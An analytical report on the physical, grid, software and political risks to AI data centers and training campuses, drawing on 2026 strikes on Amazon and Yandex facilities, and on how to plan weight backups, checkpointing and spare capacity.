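Amazon puts the zones in a region far enough apart that a fire in one should not spread to another, but within 100 km of each other so that data can move between them quickly. This layout protects customers much better from an accident in one building than from a war, because an attacker who can reach one zone can probably reach the others. Amazon acknowledged that the damage affected several zones and went beyond what its services "are designed to withstand".

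The zones also share software. Amazon explained in updates copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* that some services, such as managed databases and monitoring, could not work again until certain foundational services recovered. In September, Amazon listed all three Emirati zones as affected, although it had reported direct hits on only two buildings. Dependence on shared services is one likely reason.

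Surviving data centers also need spare capacity to take on the extra work. If three equal zones each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at 90%. If two fail, the last would have to run at 180%. Mike Chapple, an IT professor whom Chan interviewed, warns that the same problem could occur within a single zone if several of its data centers fail.

Developers who train across several sites face a similar trade-off. Campuses up to about 100 km apart can work as one cluster fairly easily, but they may also be close enough for a single grid failure, flood or war to affect them all.

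### Strikes on data centers in Ukraine and Russia

Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers in the autumn of 2026. Between September 23 and early October, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. The strikes have continued, most recently in Dnipro on December 2. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (CNews, 2026) relays the Russian defense ministry's claim that the Dnipro site processed intelligence and satellite images for Ukraine's armed forces. The ministry has made similar claims about several sites in Kyiv.

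One of the first strikes destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to MiroHost, a web hosting company. The strike disrupted service for only about one in 20 of its customers, because MiroHost had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Scientific American*).

Ukraine then hit three of the five large data centers run by Yandex, a Russian company whose businesses include search, cloud computing, taxis and payments. Reports differ slightly on the dates, and those below come from Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026) for Sasovo and Kaluga, and from Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin* for Vladimir.

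| Site | Date in October 2026 | Reported effect | AI supercomputers at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | Night of 7–8 | Fire, whole site shut down | Chervonenkis (1,592 GPUs), Lyapunov (1,096 GPUs) |
| Kaluga | Morning of 9 | Several modules out of service | None reported |
| Vladimir | Night of 10–11 | Hits on five of nine buildings, whole site shut down | Galushkin (1,088 GPUs) |

After the Vladimir strike, more than 80 of Yandex's cloud services had problems, including the one that lets other companies use its language model, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). Taxis, food delivery and payments also failed for a time, though Yandex restored some key services by October 12. The problems affected users in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia.

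A person familiar with Yandex's systems told the Russian news site The Bell that the company could cope with losing one data center, would have serious problems after losing two, and might lose core services after losing three. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites this account, which fits what happened. Yandex had apparently prepared for separate accidents rather than three losses in four days.

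### What happened to Yandex's AI computers

The three supercomputers contain 3,776 Nvidia A100s, a GPU from 2020. An A100 has roughly a third of the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so together they equal about 1,200 H100e. Seven racks at Abilene provide slightly more computing power. But Yandex trained its main language model on these machines, and more than 500 of its employees used them.

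Reporters first assumed that fire had ruined at least some of the three Yandex supercomputers. Later in October, Yandex announced that all three were undamaged, were already at new locations, and would soon start work there. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений* contains the statement, which does not include a restart date.

The science news site T-invariant reports much worse damage, as summarized in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, and T-invariant says this air carried soot into the racks and caused short circuits. It estimates that cleaning could take up to six months and replacing damaged chips could take years.

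Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage, and satellite images of Vladimir show burned roofs but not the condition of the chips underneath. The claim that Russia has permanently lost its best AI computers is therefore unproven. There is better evidence that the strikes took all three out of service and forced Yandex to move them.

Yandex probably lost some other training capacity. In September, a Yandex executive said the company uses servers to answer customers during the day and moves some of them to training at night, when traffic falls (CNews, 2026, *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА*). Damage to ordinary GPU servers could therefore slow training even if every supercomputer survived.

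Any chips that did burn will be hard to replace. American export controls have barred sales of the A100 and H100 to Russia since 2022, so Yandex can't legally buy the same system again. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* cites Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, who says that most data center equipment in Russia is imported and that world demand is high.

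Renting replacement computing capacity within Russia would also be difficult. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* cites industry estimates that customers already occupy nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity.

### How far these cases apply to a training campus

None of the damaged sites was a frontier training site. Amazon's Gulf regions were general-purpose clouds. Yandex's Kaluga campus is the largest data center in Russia, at 63 megawatts according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. By comparison, just one of the eight buildings at Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites estimates from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China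 in AI.

The cases are good evidence that drones can disable a large data center for months, that neighboring sites can fail together, and that a fire can cause damage beyond the parts of a building it burns. All of this should apply to a training campus, which has the same kinds of buildings and needs far more electricity.

They are much weaker evidence of how much of a frontier campus one attack would disable. An attack might disable one of Abilene's eight buildings, or all eight for a while if it damaged the power supply. Abilene's chips are liquid-cooled, so soot might do less harm there than T-invariant describes at Yandex. But replacing one Abilene building would cost much more, about $4.5 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

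### Grid disturbances

A fault on one power line can affect dozens of data centers without damaging any of them. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, and the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, but demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts.

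The *Incident Review* from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that all of the lost demand came from data centers and that utilities had disconnected none of it. The data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power. Many of these controls count voltage dips and, after three within a minute, keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

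The data centers had protected themselves as intended. But power plants were suddenly producing far more electricity than customers were using, which endangered the grid by pushing up frequency and voltage. In 2024 the rise was small enough for operators to correct easily.

A similar event on July 22, 2026, was two and a half times as large. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure disabled a line in Northern Virginia and 2,970 megawatts of data centers switched to backup power. The drop in load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Demand fell by a net 3,800 megawatts or so, almost 4% of PJM's total at the time. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

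*3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon, blames simultaneous switchovers on the industry's habit of copying designs from one campus to the next. Each site's settings make sense for that site, but thousands of devices with nearly the same settings react to a fault at the same time. All of a developer's campuses on one grid could therefore switch over together, even if they are hundreds of kilometers apart.

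The affected data centers kept computing because they had batteries and generators. Some of the largest AI campuses have less backup power. If such a campus used the same counting controls, three brief dips could stop a training run once the campus's batteries ran out. If the grid itself blacked out, every campus on it would need its own power at the same time.

Regulators have begun to require changes:

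- In May 2026, NERC issued an alert listing "essential actions" for grid companies that serve large computing loads.
- Texas rules that took effect on August 1 require large loads to stay connected through certain disturbances.
- On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, federal energy regulators ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by December 31.

That first set will not specify which dips a data center must ride through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027, so outside Texas many campuses will probably open before they apply. Compliance also has a drawback for operators, because more of each disturbance enters the building before it switches to backup.

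### Faults in shared software

A software error can disable several sites at once, even if they share no building, cable or country. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes an example in its account of an outage that began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other services rely on. One program regularly made a plan for directing traffic to DynamoDB's servers, and another applied it. Amazon used a single plan for the whole region because that was simpler to manage, so an error in the plan could cut off DynamoDB in every zone.

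That outage was an accident, but someone who gained control of similar software could cause one on purpose, even across sites too far apart for a single drone or storm to hit them all. Chan notes that Amazon's earlier software failures caused trouble around the world, while the effects of the Gulf strikes stayed mostly local. But engineers can often undo a software failure within a day, whereas Amazon still has no date for reopening its Bahrain site.

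Undetected corruption might be the worse outcome for a training run. If an intruder altered the software at every site, all recent checkpoints could be unusable even with every building and chip intact.

### Government orders, export controls and power limits

A government can take computing capacity without damaging anything. On November 2, 2026, President Vladimir Putin ordered the owners of private data centers in Russia to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state, as Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports. Owners may keep using the reserved capacity until a government commission calls for it, and then have 24 hours to hand it over, according to TechRadar. Customers already use nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity, so a full call-up would take about all of the spare capacity.

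If a developer lost 10% of its chips this way, it could restart the training run from a checkpoint on the remaining 90%. The run would take about 11% longer, provided the software could adapt to fewer chips. This is a mild loss compared with a fire, but the order applies to every private site in Russia on the same day, so a second campus there would not help.

An order from the operator's home government can have an even wider effect. Such an order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, even though every data center was working. Extra sites in other countries would not have helped.

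Export controls usually act more slowly, because they cut off future shipments but leave installed chips running. Yandex's best supercomputer fell from 19th in the world in November 2021 to 101st in June 2026 because others kept buying better ones. Controls also make repairable damage permanent. If 5% of a cluster's chips failed each year and the owner could not replace any, about 86% would still work after three years, which is tolerable. But if a fire destroyed half of them, the owner could not recover.

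A halt to chip production in Taiwan would affect nearly every developer. Existing clusters would continue to run, so the halt would first disrupt planned sites and any site that needed major repairs.

Local limits on power and construction hurt future capacity more than current operations. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications, according to DCD. A company that lost a building there might have to rebuild elsewhere.

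Some power limits do affect running sites. Savalia explains that federal regulators have told six grid operators to justify or change how they connect large customers, including through service options for customers willing to cut their use on request. Such an option could suit a training campus. A site that had to stop for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its computing time, and developers can save a checkpoint before a planned stop. Serving users is harder to interrupt. The requests would tend to come when the whole grid is short of power, so they could affect all of a developer's campuses on that grid at once.

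### Whether distance or allies protect a site

Distance from a war protects a site less than it used to. The Moscow Times' *Inside the Ukrainian Deep Strike Campaign* (2026) cites a count of 658 Ukrainian strikes more than 100 km beyond the border in 2025, and a pace that would reach about 800 in 2026. At least 60 Russian regions have come under attack. Strikes on warehouses have reached Yekaterinburg, more than 2,000 km from Ukraine, according to PBS's *Ukraine takes aim at Russia's economy and morale*.

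Distance still seems to make attacks less frequent. The October strikes on data centers hit six regions, all in European Russia. But most of Russia's people and industry are also there, so this may reflect where the data centers are. T-invariant considers two of Sberbank's supercomputers in Skolkovo, on the edge of Moscow, relatively safe from drones. If that assessment is right, something other than distance protects them. An isolated campus may even be easier to hit if air defenses concentrate on cities and bases.

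The largest American campuses, in states such as Texas, Indiana and Tennessee, are much farther from Russia and China than Yekaterinburg is from Ukraine. Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, argues that distance offers less protection than it used to, since an attack could come from inside the country. Stein, an investor, cites a 2022 attack on two substations in North Carolina that left about 45,000 customers without power for days. That attack is a good reason to worry about a single act of sabotage, but it is weak evidence that anyone could sustain a campaign of hundreds of strikes in the United States, as Ukraine has done in Russia. Distance probably still protects American campuses from a campaign on that scale.

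Locating a site in an allied country can increase the danger if the ally is part of the same conflict. The UAE and Bahrain became targets partly because they host American bases. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that Iran chose the Bahrain data center because it supported US military and intelligence work. It is unclear, though, whether Iran deliberately aimed at Amazon in every case. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. The UAE is reconsidering the design of its planned AI campus.

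MiroHost's reserve computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, by contrast, remained available because Russia had not extended its strikes to those countries. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* points out that Ukraine also runs many of its digital services on Amazon's cloud and can move them abroad, while Russia's allies have little capacity to offer. A developer choosing a host country should therefore consider which wars that country is likely to join, as well as how friendly its government is.

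International law gives some protection to civilian data centers. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, told Politico that a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A campus that also runs military AI would meet those conditions more easily than one used only for commercial training. But the law may not prevent an attack. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute thinks the strikes on Yandex were probably illegal.

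## Planning the redundancy

A developer can decide beforehand what would survive a war or a grid failure. Finished weights need copies in separate places. A training run needs checkpoints and a second cluster that can load them, while a service for users needs spare chips that can take over immediately. The costs are very different, since a copy of the weights fits on one large drive and a spare gigawatt campus costs tens of billions of dollars.

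### Copies of the weights

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the AI company Reflection. At two bytes per parameter, Beam's weights take up about one terabyte, so storing even a hundred copies would be cheap. Beam's weights are public, so theft isn't a concern, but when a developer keeps its weights secret, each copy is another target for thieves.

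Suppose that each storage site has a 5% chance per year of losing its copy and a 1% chance of having it stolen. These numbers are illustrative, and the table assumes that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others.

| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 3% |

The second copy lowers the risk of losing the weights by almost five percentage points and raises the risk of theft by one, which is a good trade. The third lowers the risk of loss by only a quarter of a point and raises the risk of theft by another point. Theft may also be the worse outcome, since a developer can retrain a lost model but can't undo a theft. Two or three well-guarded copies are probably enough.

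The copies that serve users are a bigger problem. With the same 1% risk per site, a company that runs its model at a dozen sites has an 11% chance of at least one theft each year. Those copies are also harder to protect, because chips normally need the decrypted weights in memory to run the model.

A backup that nobody runs can stay encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere. A thief then needs both, and a host government that seizes the drives can't read them. But if the developer loses the key, it loses the backup too. It can reduce this risk by splitting the key into three parts, any two of which can restore it.

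### How often to save a training run

Ordinary breakdowns interrupt training far more often than disasters do. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of a training run on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. The GPUs worked in step, so one failure could force all of them to restart from the last checkpoint.

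A developer that rarely saves checkpoints has to repeat a lot of work after each failure, while one that saves constantly keeps pausing the run. J. W. Young published the standard compromise in 1974:

T ≈ √(2δM)

Here T is the time between checkpoints, δ is how long each save pauses the run, and M is the average time between failures. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive the rule from the time lost per failure:

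lost time = (M ÷ T) × δ + T ÷ 2 + restart time

The run saves M ÷ T checkpoints between two failures, and each takes time δ. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so the run loses T ÷ 2 of work. A longer interval reduces the time spent saving checkpoints but increases the work lost. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives Young's rule.

If saving takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes.

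| Time between checkpoints | Minutes spent saving, per three hours | Minutes of work lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 36 | 2.5 | 38.5 |
| 19 minutes | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 60 minutes | 3 | 30 | 33 |

Even at the best interval, the run loses about a tenth of its time, not counting restarts. Shortening the pause helps more than fine-tuning the interval. Many systems copy the run's state into ordinary memory, then write it to storage while training continues, so only the brief copying step counts toward δ. A one-second pause would reduce the best interval to about two and a half minutes and the loss to 1.4%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company saves after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead. In one three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the time was productive training.

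The rule is an approximation. It works only if failures are far apart compared with the time a save takes, and it assumes a constant failure rate (*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations*, 2017). But real failures can come in bursts (*PHOENIX*, 2026).

It also assumes that the developer notices a failure quickly. If an error goes unnoticed for longer than the interval between checkpoints, the newest checkpoints may contain it, so Saxena and colleagues advise keeping more than one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of trouble on a Meta run with about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors and silent data corruption interrupted the run 37 times. The engineers traced these interruptions to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters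 out of two trillion had jumped to absurd values.

### Newer failure records

Reflection's record from November 2026 is worse than Meta's from 2024. Beam's main training run used 6,144 GPUs and took 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. The run had to recover 103 times.

| Run | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day | Share of time productive |
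|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | About 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 0.5 | Over 90% |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 0.8 | 77% |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 0.8 | 44% |

Beam's run stopped less often than Llama 3's because it used fewer GPUs, but it had more than one and a half times as many interruptions per GPU. This difference is a good reason not to plan a new cluster around an old failure rate. It doesn't show that hardware in general is getting worse, because the companies may not count interruptions the same way and Reflection used a newer generation of chips.

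Reflection lost more time to restarts than the restarts themselves took. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, but the run then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before reaching full speed. Reflection saved its fixes, including better fault detection and a different checkpoint frequency, for a planned relaunch near the end of the run. Over the last 3.4 days, 92.3% of the time was productive.

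The outlook is worse for a run that uses a whole frontier campus. At 0.8 interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day, the roughly 400,000 chips at Abilene would have one about every four and a half minutes. Restarting takes up to ten minutes with 100,000 GPUs, according to Salpekar and colleagues. If every failure stopped all the chips, the run would make almost no progress, whatever its checkpoint interval. A run that large has to keep going when part of the cluster fails.

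### Checkpoints that survive the loss of a site

A checkpoint that protects a training run against a broken GPU may not protect it against a fire. ByteDance stores backup checkpoints on machines chosen so that no single fault should destroy every copy, but because its system is built for fast restarts, those machines are in the same cluster. Some faults disable every machine at once, as when Reflection had several power failures that made its entire fleet unusable.

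Developers therefore need to keep some copies off site. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, mentions a scheduled job that copies completed checkpoints to Amazon's S3 storage service. A developer using such a service should check where the data is stored, because the same war or flood could disable both the campus and a nearby cloud region.

A checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone because it also contains the optimizer's state, which the run needs to continue as before. Beam's full checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each, almost eight times the size of its weights. Sending one takes about 1.7 hours over a 10 Gbit/s connection and about ten minutes over a 100 Gbit/s one. During reinforcement learning, Reflection saved 14.5 terabytes every two steps, so a developer with a similar run would probably send only some of its checkpoints elsewhere.

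A developer doesn't need to send every checkpoint off site. Suppose a gigawatt campus has $26 billion of computing hardware that lasts five years, so each hour of use is worth about $600,000. If the developer sends one checkpoint off site per day, losing the campus would destroy half a day of work on average, worth about $7 million. At a 5% yearly risk, the expected loss is around $360,000 per year, which is trivial for a campus of this size. Sending checkpoints more often would help a little, but having somewhere to resume training matters far more.

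The backup cluster doesn't have to be identical to the main one. During one reinforcement learning run, Reflection resized the part of its cluster that updates the weights, using five different configurations without losing the run's state. A backup cluster with a quarter of the chips could therefore continue a run at about a quarter of the speed, if the model fits in its memory.

Moving a run is still risky if nobody has tried it before. When Reflection changes clusters, it compares the training loss at each step and runs statistical tests for systematic differences. A developer should run the same checks on its backup cluster before an emergency, especially if the backup uses different chips from the main cluster.

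### When more sites help a training run

Spreading a run over more sites can make it less reliable. If each site has an illustrative 5% chance of failing in a year, and the run needs all five of its sites, the chance of an interruption is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

A run at a single site has only a 5% chance. Dispersal helps if the run can continue without the site that failed.

| Arrangement | Chance per year that the run can't continue |
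|---|---|
| One site | 5% |
| Five sites, all needed | 23% |
| Five sites, any four enough | 2.3% |
| Five sites, any three enough | 0.12% |

The developer loses an average of 5% of its chips per year whether it uses one site or five. With one site, it loses none in most years and occasionally loses all of them. With five, it loses some chips more often but rarely loses most of them.

If a developer loses one of five sites, whether the other four are enough to continue training depends on how it divided the work. If each site has a complete copy of the model, the other four can continue at about 80% of the original speed. If each site holds different layers, the remaining sites are missing part of the model, but they may still be able to restart from a checkpoint after the developer rearranges the layers, provided they have enough memory. Even if this takes a day, it is much faster than rebuilding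 a campus.

Meta has built a system that continues automatically. It divides the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model, and when one GPU fails, only its group stops. A repaired group rejoins in four steps:

1. It copies the current state from a healthy group.
2. The healthy groups meanwhile carry out the next training step.
3. The repaired group contributes a zero to that step's update, since it has done no work.
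4. Every group applies the same combined update, so they all end up with identical weights.

In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this method reduced the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that productive time would rise from 44% to 80%. Meta plans to put different groups of GPUs in different buildings, so the method might also allow training to survive the loss of a building, but the test only measured recovery from an ordinary failure. The evidence that the method doesn't harm the model comes from experiments with only 256 GPUs.

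Google's method for training across sites tolerates failures in a similar way, and Google researchers have simulated clusters far larger than any in use. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* assumes that each chip fails once a year.

| Independent groups | Productive time with 150,000 chips | Productive time with 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 58% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% |
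| 16 | 99% | 93% |

Eight groups do about as well as a single group with an eighth of the chips. These are simulated chip failures, so they are weak evidence of how often a whole site will fail, but they do show that a run can lose one group after another without stopping.

The design still depends on the program that combines the groups' updates. It runs on ordinary processors, which the researchers expect to be very stable, but a blackout would stop them along with the AI chips. If these processors are all at one campus, losing that campus stops the run everywhere, so the developer needs a way to restart the program somewhere else.

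### What the sites share

The calculations so far assume that sites fail independently, so if three sites each have a 5% risk of failing in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each site's risk comes from an event that would disable all of them. Safety engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared event has a probability of 0.5%, and each site has a separate risk of about 4.5%:

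0.5% + (4.5%)^3 ≈ 0.51%

That is about 40 times the independent figure, and adding sites barely reduces it.

| Sites | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% |

These inputs are also illustrative, and nobody has good statistics on how much of their risk AI campuses share. The shared portion could be much more than a tenth in wartime, since Amazon lost several Gulf data centers and Yandex lost three within days. If half of the risk is shared, the chance of losing all three sites is 2.5%, half the chance of losing a given site.

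If a developer keeps a third copy of the weights in the same country and with the same cloud company as the first two, it adds as much theft risk as any other copy but very little protection. The developer would do better to separate the second copy properly from the first.

| What the sites may share | How to separate the backup | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Use another grid, or give the backup its own power plant | Fewer possible locations, or more equipment |
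| Region | Move it beyond the reach of the same flood or drone campaign | Joint training needs longer connections |
| Operator | Rent from a second cloud company | Different tools, and perhaps different chips |
| Software | Keep a copy that the main site's administrators can't change or delete | Slower updates and recovery |
| Host state | Use a second country | Another government has authority over the backup |

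Few developers will separate everything, and some kinds of work are easier to separate than others. Reflection ran the test environments for Beam's reinforcement learning on more than 20 clusters across four regions and two cloud companies. Each environment is small and disposable, so losing a cluster does little harm. The tightly connected GPUs that update the model are much harder to divide this way.

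Different backups can protect against different failures. A second campus on another American grid could take over a run after a regional blackout, while an encrypted copy abroad would preserve the weights if the US government closed both campuses. The foreign copy would be nearly useless for continuing the run, but it costs almost nothing.

### The price of spare capacity

Backups of data are cheap, but backups of computing capacity are not. If N equal sites must carry the full load after one fails, the extra capacity they need is:

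extra capacity = 1 ÷ (N − 1)

AWS's *Availability with redundancy* gives the example of a service that needs ten servers at its busiest. With two zones, each must have ten, for a total of 20. With three zones, five in each are enough, for a total of 15, because any two zones still have ten if the third fails.

Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt of IT power capacity costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Its $44 billion figure is for a gigawatt of server power, which needs about 1.14 gigawatts of IT power. The table applies the $38 billion to a service that needs one gigawatt.

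| Equal sites | Extra capacity to survive losing one | Cost | Extra capacity to survive losing two | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | $38 billion | Not possible | Not applicable |
| 3 | 50% | $19 billion | 200% | $76 billion |
| 5 | 25% | $9.5 billion | 67% | $25 billion |

Spreading the load across more sites makes spare capacity cheaper, but this only works if the sites don't fail together. Five equal sites with 25% spare capacity between them can still carry the full load if an accident shuts one down. If a war or grid failure takes out two, the remaining three can carry only 75% of the load.

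The dollar figures are rough. Epoch AI uses the same cost per gigawatt for every site, although real prices depend on hardware, local wages and taxes. The estimate leaves out electricity and staff. Five small campuses may also cost more to build and guard than two large ones.

An idle second campus is hard to justify as insurance. If a $38 billion campus has a 5% chance of being lost each year, the expected loss is $1.9 billion per year, a twentieth of the price of the backup. Lost revenue and delay would have to add very large costs to justify the backup.

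Spare chips can do useful work until they are needed. Reflection uses 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for its main job and runs less important work on the other eight until the main job needs them. A developer can do the same with whole campuses. Most research and development compute goes to work other than final training runs, so the developer usually has many experiments it could pause. The drawback of this kind of backup is the delay to those experiments.

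Such a plan has to be ready before the emergency. AWS's *Zonal services* recommends having the extra servers already running, so that a service doesn't depend on starting new ones during a failure. The cloud company may limit new servers at that point, as Amazon did during the Gulf strikes. A developer that rents its backup needs a contract that reserves the chips. One that plans to pause experiments should check that the chips running them can also run its service. Both need a current copy of the weights.

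A company can save more by accepting worse service for a while. With five sites, it needs no spare capacity if it accepts serving only 80% of normal demand after losing one. It could slow free accounts or switch some users to a smaller model. Reduced service is much easier to accept for a chatbot than for a hospital system, so the company should decide in advance which customers keep full service.

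### Laws that restrict foreign backups

A backup in a second country protects against a government order or a national blackout in the first, but it may be illegal. Data localization rules require companies to keep certain data within a country. In 2018, for example, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their payment data only in India, with limited exceptions for foreign transactions.

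Laws about where data must be stored usually affect the data used with a model more than its weights. Customer documents, chat histories and some training data contain personal or financial information. A backup site abroad might be able to run the model but lack the records that a bank or hospital needs to use it. Encryption protects those records from thieves but doesn't necessarily satisfy a law about where they are stored.

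If localization rules require the backup to stay in the country, the developer can still choose a different grid, region and operator. But both sites will be under the same government and probably exposed to the same war, and in a small country they may also share a grid. The rules can therefore stop the developer from removing the shared risks that matter most.

Governments can change the rules, but it is better to start that process before a crisis. Ukraine's parliament cleared the way for government data to move to foreign clouds only about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. A developer should ask for permission when it chooses its sites. The request could be for an encrypted copy that the developer may open only after a declared emergency.

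Export rules can restrict the weights themselves. If the US government revived the AI Diffusion framework's license requirement for unpublished weights, an American developer might need a license to store a backup of its best model abroad.

### How long replacement chips take

After a fire, money may not be enough to restore the lost capacity quickly. If the buildings and power supply survive, the developer can avoid most of the construction work, but it still has to find replacement chips, and refilling Abilene would take about 400,000 of them. Insurance could pay for the chips but would not speed up their delivery. The Council on Foreign Relations also reports that insuring data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive.

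Smaller repairs can also be slow. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% per month, with many failures requiring help from the manufacturer. If 2 to 5% of machines fail each month and each repair takes a month, that share of the cluster is always out of service. Spare machines on site can cover these failures, but not the loss of a building.

A developer could store enough chips to replace a whole campus, but the chips would lose value quickly. If compute per watt keeps doubling about every two years, chips stored for two years would be about half as efficient as new ones. Most developers would do better to use their spare chips at another campus and arrange priority for future deliveries. A company under export controls, such as Yandex, has more reason to stockpile chips or spread them over several locations, because it may not be able to buy replacements.

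## Choosing a placement when verification and resilience conflict

A developer that fears an attack has reason to spread its chips out, bury them or surround them with air defenses, but inspectors can find and count chips more easily when they are in a few open buildings. The United Arab Emirates now faces this tradeoff with the largest AI campus planned outside the United States. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and a month later Iran named the campus as a possible target.

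### The bargain behind the UAE–US AI campus

On May 15, 2025, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled a plan for 5 gigawatts of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a single campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) that the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and approved providers would have access to the chips, and the two governments would work together to check customers' identities.

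The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep chips from being diverted to third countries. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. In return, it would get advanced Nvidia chips.

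The number of chips is less certain. While the deal was still under negotiation, Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) cited unnamed people who gave a figure of 500,000 a year through 2027. G42 would keep 20% of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. At 500,000 a year, that would be 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for everyone else.

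The first approval, in November 2025, was much smaller. The Commerce Department allowed G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A gigawatt of capacity is roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the institute urged the department to publish them. Unless they are published, outsiders can't tell whether they include anything like an inspection.

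In July 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the general license requirement but exempts Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and a list of approved companies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names eight American companies on the list, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, as well as the Emirati company G42 and its subsidiary Core42. G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again.

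This weakens one of Washington's tools for verification. A supplier state can attach conditions to each license, but an approved company no longer needs a license. The Commerce Department still has an export control officer in the UAE, and rules against certain users and uses still apply. The April deadline for G42 is also a chance to set new terms.

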